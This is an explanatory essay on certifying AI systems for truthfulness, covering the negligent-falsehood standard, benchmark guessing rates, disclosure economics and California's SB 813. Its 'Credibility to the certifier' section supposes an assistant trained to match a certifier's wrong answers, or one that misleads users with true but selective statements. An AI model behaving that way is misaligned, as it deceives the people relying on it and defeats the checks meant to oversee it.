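# Truthfulness certification for AI systems: optional label, purchasing condition or legal requirement

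## What a truthfulness certificate is and how binding it can be

A truthfulness certificate is a finding by an outside body that an AI system's factual statements meet a published standard. Truthfulness here means not stating falsehoods, so a certifier judges what the system says, not what it may believe or intend. As of December 2026, no government or market appears to run a full certificate of this kind for general AI systems, though proposals exist. For example, *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) lists truthfulness among six principles for certifying AI, along with fairness and privacy.

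Anyone who sets up such a certificate has to decide how binding to make it. Suppose an assistant called Tally answers questions about medicines, tax and housing benefits. A government could let Tally's developer choose whether to seek a certificate and display it on the product page. A city housing office could refuse to buy Tally without one. Or a law could keep Tally off the market until a certifier passes it. The test might have the same questions and pass mark in each case, but a developer that failed it would lose only a selling point if the certificate were optional, and would be unable to sell Tally at all if the law required one.

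### The standard: avoiding negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out a detailed proposal for standards of this kind, at a time when GPT-3 was the state of the art. They start by separating truthfulness from honesty:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

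A certifier can check truthfulness by comparing an AI system's statements with the facts, but checking honesty requires finding out what the system believes, which is very hard for an arbitrary system and may not make sense for some. A system could also meet an honesty standard while stating falsehoods. If training rewards it both for being honest and for stating some useful falsehood, it can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

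Any AI system that makes many statements will get some wrong, so the proposed standard is to avoid *negligent* falsehoods. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

Suppose Tally tells a user that a cold remedy is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. The evaluators first estimate how likely this is to be false, using all the evidence now available, including any that came out after Tally answered. They hold confident claims to a stricter standard than tentative ones, so a claim that is probably true can still fail if Tally presented it as certain. The evaluators then ask whether an AI system could have known better at the time. Tally was not negligent if the only evidence of danger appeared the next morning, but it was negligent if nearly every comparable assistant would have warned the user or admitted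 to not knowing.

Tally is compared with other systems because measuring it against its own abilities would reward companies for deploying weak systems. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison fails when all the assistants in a field have the same incentive to state the same falsehood, because none of them then looks negligent. In their alternative, evaluators score statements for accuracy from 0 to 1, a benchmark group of AI systems learns to predict those scores, and a statement counts as negligent when both the evaluators and the benchmark group put it below a threshold. Under both methods, the standard rises as AI improves, so a pass from two years ago is a weaker finding than a pass today.

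### Who does what, and what certification needs

In the 2021 scheme, a developer builds the system and a certifier examines it before release. After release, an adjudicator rules on challenged statements. Evans and colleagues also distinguish the user from the "principal", who decides where to deploy the system. For Tally, the principal might be the housing office and the user a tenant.

The two kinds of check partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If Tally states a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, a certifier needs thousands of test questions to estimate the rate, and will have to automate much of the marking. The questions also have to resemble what real users ask, which is difficult for an assistant that people can ask anything. An adjudicator works from real conversations, but needs a record of them and somebody to notice the falsehood.

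Evans and colleagues list in a table what certification requires:

- comprehensive access to the system before deployment;
- a way to assess the truthfulness of a whole system, as opposed to single statements;
- a guarantee that the deployed system is the one the certifier examined;
- people who treat certified systems differently from uncertified ones.

They also warn that certifiers who do not know how to evaluate a new design could hold back innovation, and that somebody could abuse the process to demand "brainwashed" systems.

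It is hard to guarantee that users get the same system that was certified. A user talking to Tally over the internet cannot inspect the software, and the paper identifies no general technical solution. It suggests occasional audits, with severe consequences (including loss of the certificate) for a developer that swaps systems. Frequent releases make the problem worse. Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A certifier that took two months to assess each model would not have reported on the first until after the fourth was released.

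The last requirement on the list, different treatment, raises the question of how binding certification should be. Evans and colleagues describe two arrangements. Under optional standards, a body offers certificates that developers may display if they pass, and the scheme relies on customers wanting truthful systems. The same body could hear complaints and revoke certificates. Mandatory standards apply by default to every system in some domain, so users don't need to look for a certificate.

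A domain can be a whole country, with licensed exceptions for people such as researchers who study untruthful systems. It can also be one industry or a single app store. An app store can make a standard mandatory for developers without any law behind it. The paper does not favor any one of these domains, but notes that broader domains promise larger benefits and carry larger risks of harmful overregulation.

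### Registration, certification and licensing

Optional and mandatory are rather coarse categories. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished three levels of control over occupations such as medicine and accountancy. Under *registration*, people must put their names on an official list to practise, and the authorities cannot turn them away. Under *certification*, an agency vouches for people who have shown a skill, but everyone else may still practise. In Friedman's example, anyone in most American states could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed a test could use the title "certified public accountant". Under *licensing*, practising without permission is an offence.

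Friedman thought the usual argument for licensing, that customers cannot judge quality, supports only certification, which gives customers the information and still lets them choose an uncertified practitioner. He considered harm to third parties a more serious argument for licensing. The standard example is an incompetent doctor whose mistakes start an epidemic.

This carries over to Tally fairly well. A person who picks Tally knowing that it has no certificate is in the position Friedman had in mind. But a tenant whose housing office picked Tally didn't make that choice and may have no other way to get an answer. Someone who reads a false claim that Tally wrote and a stranger reposted didn't choose Tally either. So the case for going beyond a label depends a good deal on how many of the people who rely on a system had a say in choosing it.

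The word "certification" can cause confusion because Friedman defines it as voluntary, while Evans and colleagues use it for the evaluation itself, which a law could make optional or compulsory. The second usage suits AI better because several different obligations can rely on one test result. Registration involves no finding about truthfulness, but a public list of deployed assistants would still help an adjudicator work out whom to hold responsible.

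### The range of obligations

Several intermediate forms lie between a developer's own promise and a full licence. The table lists them roughly from least to most binding.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who checks | What Tally may do without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-declaration:** the developer states that Tally meets a standard | Only a developer that chooses to make the statement | No outside body beforehand | Go on sale anywhere and advertise itself as truthful, subject to ordinary law on false advertising |
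| **Third-party label:** an outside body tests Tally and lets the developer display the result | Developers that sign up, through their contract with the body | The labelling body | Go on sale anywhere and claim truthfulness, without that body's mark |
| **Protected claim:** the law reserves a word or mark for systems that meet a standard | Anyone who uses the word or mark | A body that the law recognises, plus whoever polices misuse | Go on sale anywhere, without the reserved word or mark |
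| **Compulsory disclosure of a score:** every developer must publish a measured result | Every developer within the law's scope | An outside tester, or the developer under rules that allow audits | Stay on sale with a bad score, but not with no score |
| **Purchasing condition:** a buyer accepts only certified systems | Developers that want to sell to that buyer | The buyer, or a certifier the buyer trusts | Go on sale to everyone else |
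| **Compulsory minimum standard:** the law sets a level that every system must reach | Every developer within the law's scope | A regulator, usually after release; the developer may have to test first | Go on sale without prior permission, if it does in fact reach the level |
| **Pre-deployment approval:** nobody may offer Tally until a regulator or authorised body has passed it | Every developer within the law's scope | The regulator or authorised body, before release | Nothing within the law's scope, apart from exempt uses such as research |

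The protected claim is the closest match to Friedman's accountants. It is voluntary in that a developer can ignore it, but it still needs a statute and somebody to enforce it. With an ordinary third-party label, a rival body can launch a laxer mark with a similar name. Reserving the word "truthful" prevents this, but requires the law to define it.

Compulsory disclosure requires every developer to publish a test score but sets no minimum. Under a voluntary scheme, a buyer who sees no label on Tally cannot tell whether it failed the test or never took it. That uncertainty contributes to what economists call adverse selection, in which worse sellers become over-represented because buyers cannot judge quality. A published score, such as 40 out of 100, reduces that uncertainty.

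How strongly a purchasing condition binds a developer depends on the buyer. If one city housing office requires certificates, Tally's developer can sell elsewhere. If a national government requires them, the developer may find it cheaper to certify every copy than to maintain two versions, and customers the condition does not legally cover would then get certified copies too. The order in the table is therefore only rough. For a company with no public-sector customers, for example, a disclosure law is a much heavier burden than a purchasing condition.

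A minimum standard and pre-deployment approval can use the same pass mark, but they differ in timing and in who has to prove what. Under a minimum standard, Tally can launch without prior approval, and a regulator that thinks it falls short must gather the evidence and act while people are already using it. Under pre-deployment approval, the developer must satisfy the regulator first, and every week of delay costs the developer money and keeps users waiting for a product that may be better than what they have. Approval is the better tool when a single bad release could do irreversible damage. It is harder to justify for errors that turn up gradually and that a developer can fix with an update.

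Both forms also assume that somebody can withdraw a failing system. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, strain that assumption.

A government can use several forms at once. It might require every assistant to have a score, buy only assistants that score above a certain level, and require prior approval for those that advise on medicines.

### What a label could show today

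Part of the measurement that a label would need already exists. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge covering business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives its current size as 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words. The firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

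guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it does not have the right answer and should say so.

The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in late October, according to a figure published with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A label would have to state the reasoning setting, which was high for the Google models and maximum for the other two.

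A guessing rate of 59% does not mean that most of what a model says is false, though a buyer who saw the figure on a label might well think so. The falsehood rate is the share of a system's factual statements that are false on a defined set of questions, and it can be far lower than the guessing rate. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Carbon's is 54 and Opus 5.5's is 48. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description implies, the shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated from the net score and the guessing rate. For Carbon, whose guessing rate is 11%, let *r* be the share of questions right and *w* the share wrong. Then *r* − *w* = 0.54 and *w* = 0.11 × (1 − *r*), which gives *r* ≈ 0.59 and *w* ≈ 0.046.

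| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing rate | 11% | 50% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | about 59% | about 65% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | about 5% | about 17% |
| Wrong answers, out of all answers clearly right or wrong | about 7% | about 21% |

The bottom row is the closest measure here to a falsehood rate. Carbon still looks better on it, but the gap is about three to one, compared with more than four to one for the guessing rates. Opus 5.5 also gets more questions right. The better choice for Tally depends on whether a missing answer or a wrong one does more harm to the person asking.

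A system can also achieve a low guessing rate by declining to answer. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with little knowledge. Evans and colleagues had noted that a system that makes no statements at all fully satisfies their definition of truthfulness. A sensible label would therefore report both the falsehood rate and the share of questions the system answers.

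The falsehood rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) described the benchmark's original questions as difficult, and the October 2026 revision removed those that models had largely mastered. A 21% falsehood rate on this set therefore probably overstates how often the same model is wrong about ordinary matters, though it is unclear by how much. The revision also makes scores hard to compare over time. In September, before the revision took effect, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the new questions, so it does not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

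Artificial Analysis keeps some of the benchmark's questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. The gap would probably be wider if developers had been training on the public questions.

### Credibility to the certifier

A more basic objection to truthfulness certificates is that a certifier has no direct access to the truth. It passes assistants whose statements agree with its reference answers, its experts and perhaps other AI systems. On this view, a certificate measures how credible a system is to its certifier, and calling the result "truthfulness" encourages more trust than the test can support.

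The distinction matters because developers will train their systems to pass. Training to pass is nearly the same as training to be truthful when the certifier's answers are right. But if one of those answers is wrong, an assistant that answers correctly loses marks, and its developer has a reason to train it to stop giving the correct answer. Errors that almost everyone shares are the worst case, because nobody is likely to complain about them.

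A related worry is that a test that catches only false statements would miss true statements that mislead users. Tally might correctly tell a tenant that most appeals against a benefits decision fail, but omit that appeals on the tenant's particular grounds usually succeed. If the certificate has made the tenant more trusting, and somebody profits from discouraging appeals, the test could shift deception from false statements to misleading true ones, which users find harder to spot.

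Evans and colleagues anticipate some of this. They accept that any mechanism for judging truth will make errors, and they want evaluators to treat many judgements as provisional and keep revisiting them. They would also let assistants dissent tentatively from the accepted view. They propose follow-up questions to catch misleading truths, such as asking the assistant whether a neutral third party would judge its last answer misleading. If so, a truthful assistant would have to admit it. This seems useful to a certifier, who can ask such questions thousands of times during testing. It is less useful to the tenant, who has no reason to be suspicious and so will not ask.

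How much the objection matters depends on the subject. Questions about tenancy rules or known drug interactions have settled answers that people can look up, so the gap between what a competent certifier finds credible and what is true should be small. The gap widens when the system understands a topic better than its evaluators do. They must then either penalise claims they cannot verify, which deprives users of the system's knowledge, or accept those claims and lose the ability to catch a lie. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, which was a much safer assumption then than it is now.

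The objection seems right about what a certifier can honestly claim. A certifier can defend the finding "Wrong in 7% of its answers to these questions, as marked by this body in October", but not "truthful" on its own. The objection also matters more as the obligation gets stricter. If a certifier wrongly fails Tally under a voluntary label, Tally loses the label, but people can still hear its answer. If approval is required before deployment, the same mistake keeps a correct answer from everyone.

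## Would developers seek a certificate if they did not have to?

Some developers probably would, if testing is cheap and enough buyers look for the label. Economists argue that once the best sellers disclose their quality, nearly all the others will too, provided buyers treat a missing label as a bad sign. Experiments suggest that many people don't. Lawmakers in several American states have therefore considered giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but that protection is worth most to the developers whose systems do the most harm.

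### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains adverse selection, with used cars as the main example. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") offers what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep their cars, so the average car on the market gets worse. Buyers realise this and offer less, which drives out the owners of the next-best cars.

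In Akerlof's numerical example the market disappears, even though buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. Suppose that owners' valuations are spread evenly upwards from zero and that the going price is $1,000. Only owners who value their car below $1,000 will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't pay $1,000, and the same calculation rules out every lower price.

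The market for AI assistants probably wouldn't collapse like this. Serving one more user costs a developer fairly little, so the maker of an unusually truthful assistant has no reason to withdraw it because buyers can't recognise its truthfulness. Developers are more likely to invest too little in truthfulness. Reducing falsehoods costs money, and it may drive users away if the assistant has to admit ignorance more often. A developer that can't show buyers the result has little reason to pay for it. People learn something about an assistant by using it, but they often fail to notice the most damaging falsehoods.

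### Why a missing label could become a bad sign

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, explain why sellers might disclose their quality without being required to. Suppose sellers can prove their quality at no cost. The best seller will do so, because otherwise it gets only the price of an average product. The average among the silent sellers then falls, so the next-best seller also gains by disclosing. This continues until every seller except the worst has disclosed, and buyers correctly conclude that a seller who stays silent is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a voluntary label would give buyers as much information as a law that made every developer publish a score, and there would be little reason to pass the law.

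Suppose that 10% of Tally's statements are false, and that its three rivals have falsehood rates of 2%, 5% and 14%. A buyer who knows an assistant's rate will pay $20 minus $1 for each percentage point. For an assistant without a label, buyers pay according to the average rate of all unlabelled assistants. If no assistant has a label, that average is (2 + 5 + 10 + 14) ÷ 4 = 7.75, so each one sells for $12.25.

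The table works downwards from the most truthful assistant. At each row, everyone above has already certified.

| Falsehood rate | Price with a label | Price without a label | Gain from the label | Certifies at $1 a sale? | Certifies at $4.50 a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $18 | 20 − 7.75 = $12.25 | $5.75 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | $15 | 20 − (5 + 10 + 14) ÷ 3 = $10.33 | $4.67 | Yes | Yes |
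| 10% (Tally) | $10 | 20 − (10 + 14) ÷ 2 = $8 | $2 | Yes | No |
| 14% | $6 | 20 − 14 = $6 | $0 | No | No |

When certification costs $1, only the developer of the 14% assistant doesn't certify, so buyers can infer that assistant's rate from the missing label. Tally's developer certifies reluctantly. It keeps $9 after the fee, less than the $12.25 it received before anyone had a label, but without a label it would now receive only $8.

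At $4.50, the 5% assistant still certifies, though it gains only 17 cents. Tally no longer certifies, so buyers can't tell it from the 14% assistant and pay $8 for either. The 14% assistant therefore earns $2 more than it would if buyers knew its rate.

Keep the fee at $4.50, but suppose that half the buyers ignore labels and pay $12.25 for any assistant. A label then raises the price only for the other half. The 2% assistant would sell for an average of (18 + 12.25) ÷ 2 = $15.13, leaving $10.63 after the fee, which is less than the $12.25 it would bring in without a label. The other three had less to gain from a label, so no developer would certify. A lower fee can offset a good deal of this inattention: at $1, developers would still certify the 2% and 5% assistants, and Tally would just break even.

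In the example, the four prices still average $12.25 with a $1 fee, so the developers together pay $3 in fees and receive no more money than before. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) argues more generally that when disclosure is costly, sellers may do more of it than is good for society. A label is worth its cost only if it helps buyers choose or gets developers to improve. The incentive to improve could be large. If Tally's developer cuts its rate from 10% to 5%, a labelled Tally sells for $5 more. Without labels, the same cut lowers the average rate by only 1.25 points, and Tally shares the gain equally with its rivals.

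### What the argument needs

Unravelling depends on several conditions, and AI strains most of them.

- **Sellers can prove their quality and can't fake the proof.** A developer's own statement doesn't achieve this unless the law punishes false ones. An outside certifier does, if the certifier is competent and honest.
- **Proof costs less than the gain.** A developer that releases a new model every few weeks may have to pay for each one, and a fee that looks small per test can add up to more than the label earns.
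- **Buyers know that the seller could have got a label.** Few people will have heard of a new scheme, so silence tells them very little at first.
- **Buyers agree on what is better.** Some users would accept more wrong answers in return for more right ones. They wouldn't necessarily pay extra for the lowest falsehood rate.
- **Buyers notice the label and think about what its absence means.**

A study of salad dressing provides some evidence on the last condition from outside AI. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Alan Mathios (2000) used supermarket sales data from before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattiest ones did not, roughly as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. But the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to show their fat content. If shoppers had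 already been drawing the right conclusion from the missing labels, the new labels should have made little difference.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) tested the idea in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. First players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers guessed too high when the number was withheld, and the players who withheld numbers expected this. Guessers became more sceptical after repeated feedback on their mistakes.

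Users of AI assistants mostly don't get that feedback. If Tally gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal, the tenant may find out weeks later, or may never trace the rejected appeal to Tally. Even someone who catches the error is unlikely to connect it with the missing label. Business customers that test assistants before buying are better placed to learn, so a scheme aimed at them has a better chance of unravelling than one aimed at the public.

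### Whether people value AI labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), is an early study of labels for AI itself. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 more. Participants considered low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI, with an existing Swiss mark, the Digital Trust Label, as the example of a certificate. The label raised their trust in the AI and their stated willingness to use it. The effect was larger for high-stakes uses.

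That is encouraging for a label on medical or legal assistants, but it doesn't establish that a developer would earn back the fee. The researchers showed people the label and asked what they would do. A real customer has to notice the label among everything else on a product page, may have to pay more for the labelled product, and can choose a faster rival that has no label. Another difficulty is that a truthfulness certificate is a claim about how well a model performs. In the interviews, people thought that labels could ease worries about data, such as privacy, but were less sure that they could settle concerns about performance.

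*In Seal We Trust?* (Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) reported a weaker result. In a pre-registered online experiment, seals on AI systems generally did not change how much participants trusted the systems, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This suggests that an unknown certifier can't offer developers much at first, so an established testing body or a government may have to endorse the certificate.

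A truthfulness label might also show an accuracy figure instead of a seal. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019) asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. They varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy that participants observed. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on what participants had observed. People may rely on a published figure even more with a general assistant, because they can't easily check its answers.

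None of these experiments measured what people would pay. Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert (2022) came closer in a study whose title gives the result: *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI*. More than 1,000 people in Germany chose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price and several other features. The choices were hypothetical, and truthfulness wasn't one of the features, but the result suggests that people may not pay for every quality they approve of.

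*Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Hadfield, Arai and colleagues, 2024) reports on two years of work by a group of academics, auditors and companies. According to the paper, certifiers have to build tests and train staff, and developers have to organise their records, before the first certificate can be issued. Neither will spend the money without reasonable signs of demand, and the group found those signs weak. It wanted governments, helped by companies with large purchasing budgets, to provide stronger ones.

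Demand is also fragile, because a label loses its value if poor systems can get it. In *AI Certification*, Peter Cihon and colleagues (2021) treat a certificate as a signal to outsiders of something only the developer can normally see. They draw on management research to describe two ways in which certification fails. An organisation may display the symbol without following the practice behind it, or it may follow the practice faithfully without achieving the scheme's purpose. The first would happen if Tally's developer had one version certified and deployed another. The second would happen if Tally passed every test question but still gave real users false answers.

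Cihon and colleagues also recommend that AI certificates emphasise things that keep their value as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers. This is sensible for a general certificate but hard to apply to truthfulness. A certificate for staff training would stay current longer than one for a falsehood rate, but a tenant would learn almost nothing from it about whether to believe Tally. It would also be easier for a careless developer to get, and an easy certificate can attract the wrong applicants, as the web privacy seal TRUSTe did.

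### How far a certificate already helps in court

Even if buyers won't pay for a certificate, a developer might want one as a defence against lawsuits, and it could help even where no statute mentions it. A negligence case depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations*, describes how American courts look to voluntary standards to decide what that means. One federal court in Florida accepted advisory guidelines as evidence of the proper standard of care but said they were not conclusive. A strict liability case depends on whether the product was defective, however careful its maker was. Courts in most states consider industry standards in these cases too, although a minority do not.

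Complying with these standards helps a company least when it knew about the problem. Courts deciding on punitive damages often treat compliance as a sign of good faith, but Fryc lists exceptions. One manufacturer had followed industry standards while resisting safer designs to save money. Another company knew of a remaining danger and neither warned people nor fixed it. Similarly, a certificate would probably do little for Tally's developer if its records contained months of complaints about the false drug advice that injured the plaintiff.

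A well-known standard also puts pressure on developers that ignore it, because a plaintiff can ask why they didn't do what their competitors did. Fryc argues that frameworks that began as voluntary are becoming the baseline for reasonable conduct. The two main ones are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO 42001, an international standard. Both concern how an organisation manages risk, so a company could follow either one carefully and still sell an assistant with a high falsehood rate.

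Texas has gone further by writing a reward into its AI law. Fryc reports that developers and deployers there have an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the facts behind it are true, if they comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. The defence also covers violations that a company discovers itself, for example through an internal review, which is good because it rewards companies for looking. But only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence doesn't help against a lawsuit by an injured user. The law also mostly targets AI built for particular harmful purposes, which don't include making ordinary false statements, so a developer would gain almost nothing under it from a truthfulness certificate.

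Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability claims if the developers tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practice. Developers would also have to give the state attorney general a data sheet describing the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and test results. Colorado's original AI act contained a similar defence, but a working group later removed all mention of outside standards from its proposed revision.

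### The rise and fall of protection in California's SB 813

California came closest to rewarding certification itself. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent certification of AI, sponsored SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman explains that a company would choose to meet a higher standard of care than is normal in its industry, in an area such as children's safety, and would get some legal protection in exchange. The protection shrank as the bill went through the legislature.

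| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which other evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | Nothing special |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

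The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a staff analysis, makes the sharpest criticism of the March version. It describes the protection as near-total immunity. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff thought the rule would even discourage companies from investigating such problems, since they would lose the defence only if somebody showed that they had caused the harm intentionally. After certification, a developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier asked.

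The staff also worried that private certifiers, competing for developers' business, would each have a reason to set an easier test than their rivals. The attorney general would choose the certifiers but could not change their plans, and a bad certifier's only penalty would be losing its status. Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier. A group of consumer organisations added that a developer would keep its protection while the state was removing its certifier.

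### Who would want the protection

The economic case for liability protection is weaker than the case for a published score. If each percentage point of falsehoods costs a developer 10 cents per sale in damages, the developers of the same four assistants, with falsehood rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 14%, pay 20 cents, 50 cents, $1 and $1.40 per sale. In this example, a certificate costs 25 cents per sale and gives full immunity, and buyers ignore it.

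If the certifier passes everyone, the developers of three of the four assistants will apply. The developer of the 2% assistant won't, because the fee is higher than the damages it would avoid. The developer of the 14% assistant gains most. When buyers can see each assistant's rate and pay more for a better one, the order reverses and the developer of the best assistant gains most.

A strict pass mark changes this. Suppose the certifier passes only assistants with a rate of 5% or lower. Without a certificate, Tally's developer could save 50 cents a sale in damages by improving from 10% to 5%. With one, it would save the whole dollar and pay the 25-cent fee, for a net gain of 75 cents. Immunity therefore gives the developer an extra reason to reach the pass mark, but it also removes the reason to go further, because improving from 5% to 2% would save another 30 cents a sale under ordinary law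 and nothing with immunity.

So liability protection shelters careless developers when the test is easy, and pushes them to improve when the test is hard, though only up to the pass mark. This makes the staff's worry about competing certifiers the central one, because developers have more to gain from an easy certifier when its certificate gives them immunity than when it gives them only a badge.

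The example leaves out a benefit of the bill for careful developers, who can be sued over harm they did not cause and have to pay lawyers even if they win. Such a developer may value a quick way to end those cases more than its low falsehood rate would suggest. Supporters of SB 813 also argued that independent experts could update their standards faster than a legislature could. If the standard stayed above normal industry practice, as Freedman promised, careless developers would have to change before they could use the shield. But lawmakers would be giving up injured people's claims based on standards that nobody had yet written.

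The committee responded by replacing immunity with a presumption of reasonable care, a change that the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records in the May version. A presumption is safer than immunity because a plaintiff can defeat it with evidence that the developer was careless, and such evidence is easier to find when the developer was. But it is a weak reward for certification, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness in a normal negligence case, so the presumption changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original defence, had made the related point that a company could already argue in court that it had met a good standard.

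Any reward of this kind would also leave out most of the harms a truthfulness certificate is meant to prevent. The bill covered claims for personal injury and property damage. Protection from such claims could be valuable to Tally's developer if Tally gives dangerous advice about medicines. But if Tally misstates a tax rule or talks a tenant out of a valid appeal, the loss is financial, and the bill would not have rewarded the developer for avoiding it. Many false statements never lead to a lawsuit because the people who believe them don't find out they are false.

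By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). That is a fairly accurate description of the remaining scheme, but TechNet had also opposed the bill when it included the incentives, so the complaint is little evidence of what would have won its support.

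### What California and Virginia have now

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must show their qualifications and say which benchmarks and methods they will use. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) allows a verifier to charge the companies it assesses, but not to make the fee depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to pass everyone, but a developer can still choose the verifier it expects to be easiest.

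No developer has to use a verifier, and the state must say publicly that it does not endorse any system. The courtroom clause makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim about harm, which is close to how Fryc says courts already treat voluntary standards. The clause refers to the performance of an audit, so a plaintiff might well use an unfavourable one against the developer that paid for it.

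The law also lost a feature that could have worked as a signal to buyers. The June version would have created a commission to publish a minimum standard for complying with the law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes a supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, which valued the upper tier as a credible way for better developers to show that they exceed the minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not master every field that uses AI. The final law has neither the commission nor the two tiers, and it defines an AI audit as a check on a company's internal controls, processes or systems for complying with state law.

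That does not establish that a system is truthful. False answers were part of the case for the legislation. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* cites a large study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. But the law does not set a falsehood rate or require verifiers to measure one. A verifier could offer a truthfulness test as an extra service, and its state designation might make the result more credible, but the developer would still need a commercial reason to buy it.

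A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Industry groups had written in 2025 that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no full set of standards for the audits or the auditors' conduct. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* says that AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. By Friedman's definitions, this comes close to licensing the auditors, while the systems they examine need no licence. The law should make fake audits rarer, though it could raise prices by keeping some auditors out. State officials estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

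Some people expect the voluntary stage to be temporary. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards more audits that are "required or expected". OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. A developer might reasonably want this even if it would not buy a voluntary certificate. In the earlier example, the developer of the most truthful assistant gave up on certification because half the buyers ignored the certificate. A universal requirement would at least impose the same cost on its rivals. Illinois has already made annual safety audits compulsory for large developers.

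Other states have considered voluntary schemes. Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation* counted certification bills in at least four of them. The bills follow a model that Fathom based on Underwriters Laboratories, the private body that certifies light bulbs and other electrical goods. In its letter to the Assembly committee, TechNet mentions a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warns that developers could face conflicting ideas of best practice. Competing voluntary labels from several states would also make it harder for buyers to learn what a missing label means.

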